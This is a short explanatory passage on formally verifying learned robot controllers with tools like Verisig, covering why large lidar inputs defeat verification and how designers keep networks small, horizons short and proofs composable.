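According to Manganaris and colleagues, the complexity that makes learned robots capable also makes them hard to analyse. A full lidar scan has 26 times as many beams as the largest scan Verisig could handle in the racing study.

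A designer who wants a proof therefore has to plan for it before training. For tools like Verisig, this means few sensor inputs, a small network with smooth activation functions, a short horizon, and several training runs from which to choose the least sensitive result. The follow-up study on the racing car kept the horizon short by proving each kind of track segment safe separately and then joining the proofs, so the length of the track did not matter. Le and colleagues also recommend designing the controller and its verification together, with shorter planning horizons and simpler cost functions. If the task allows a rule like the one for the highway car, a designer can avoid long chains of reachable sets.
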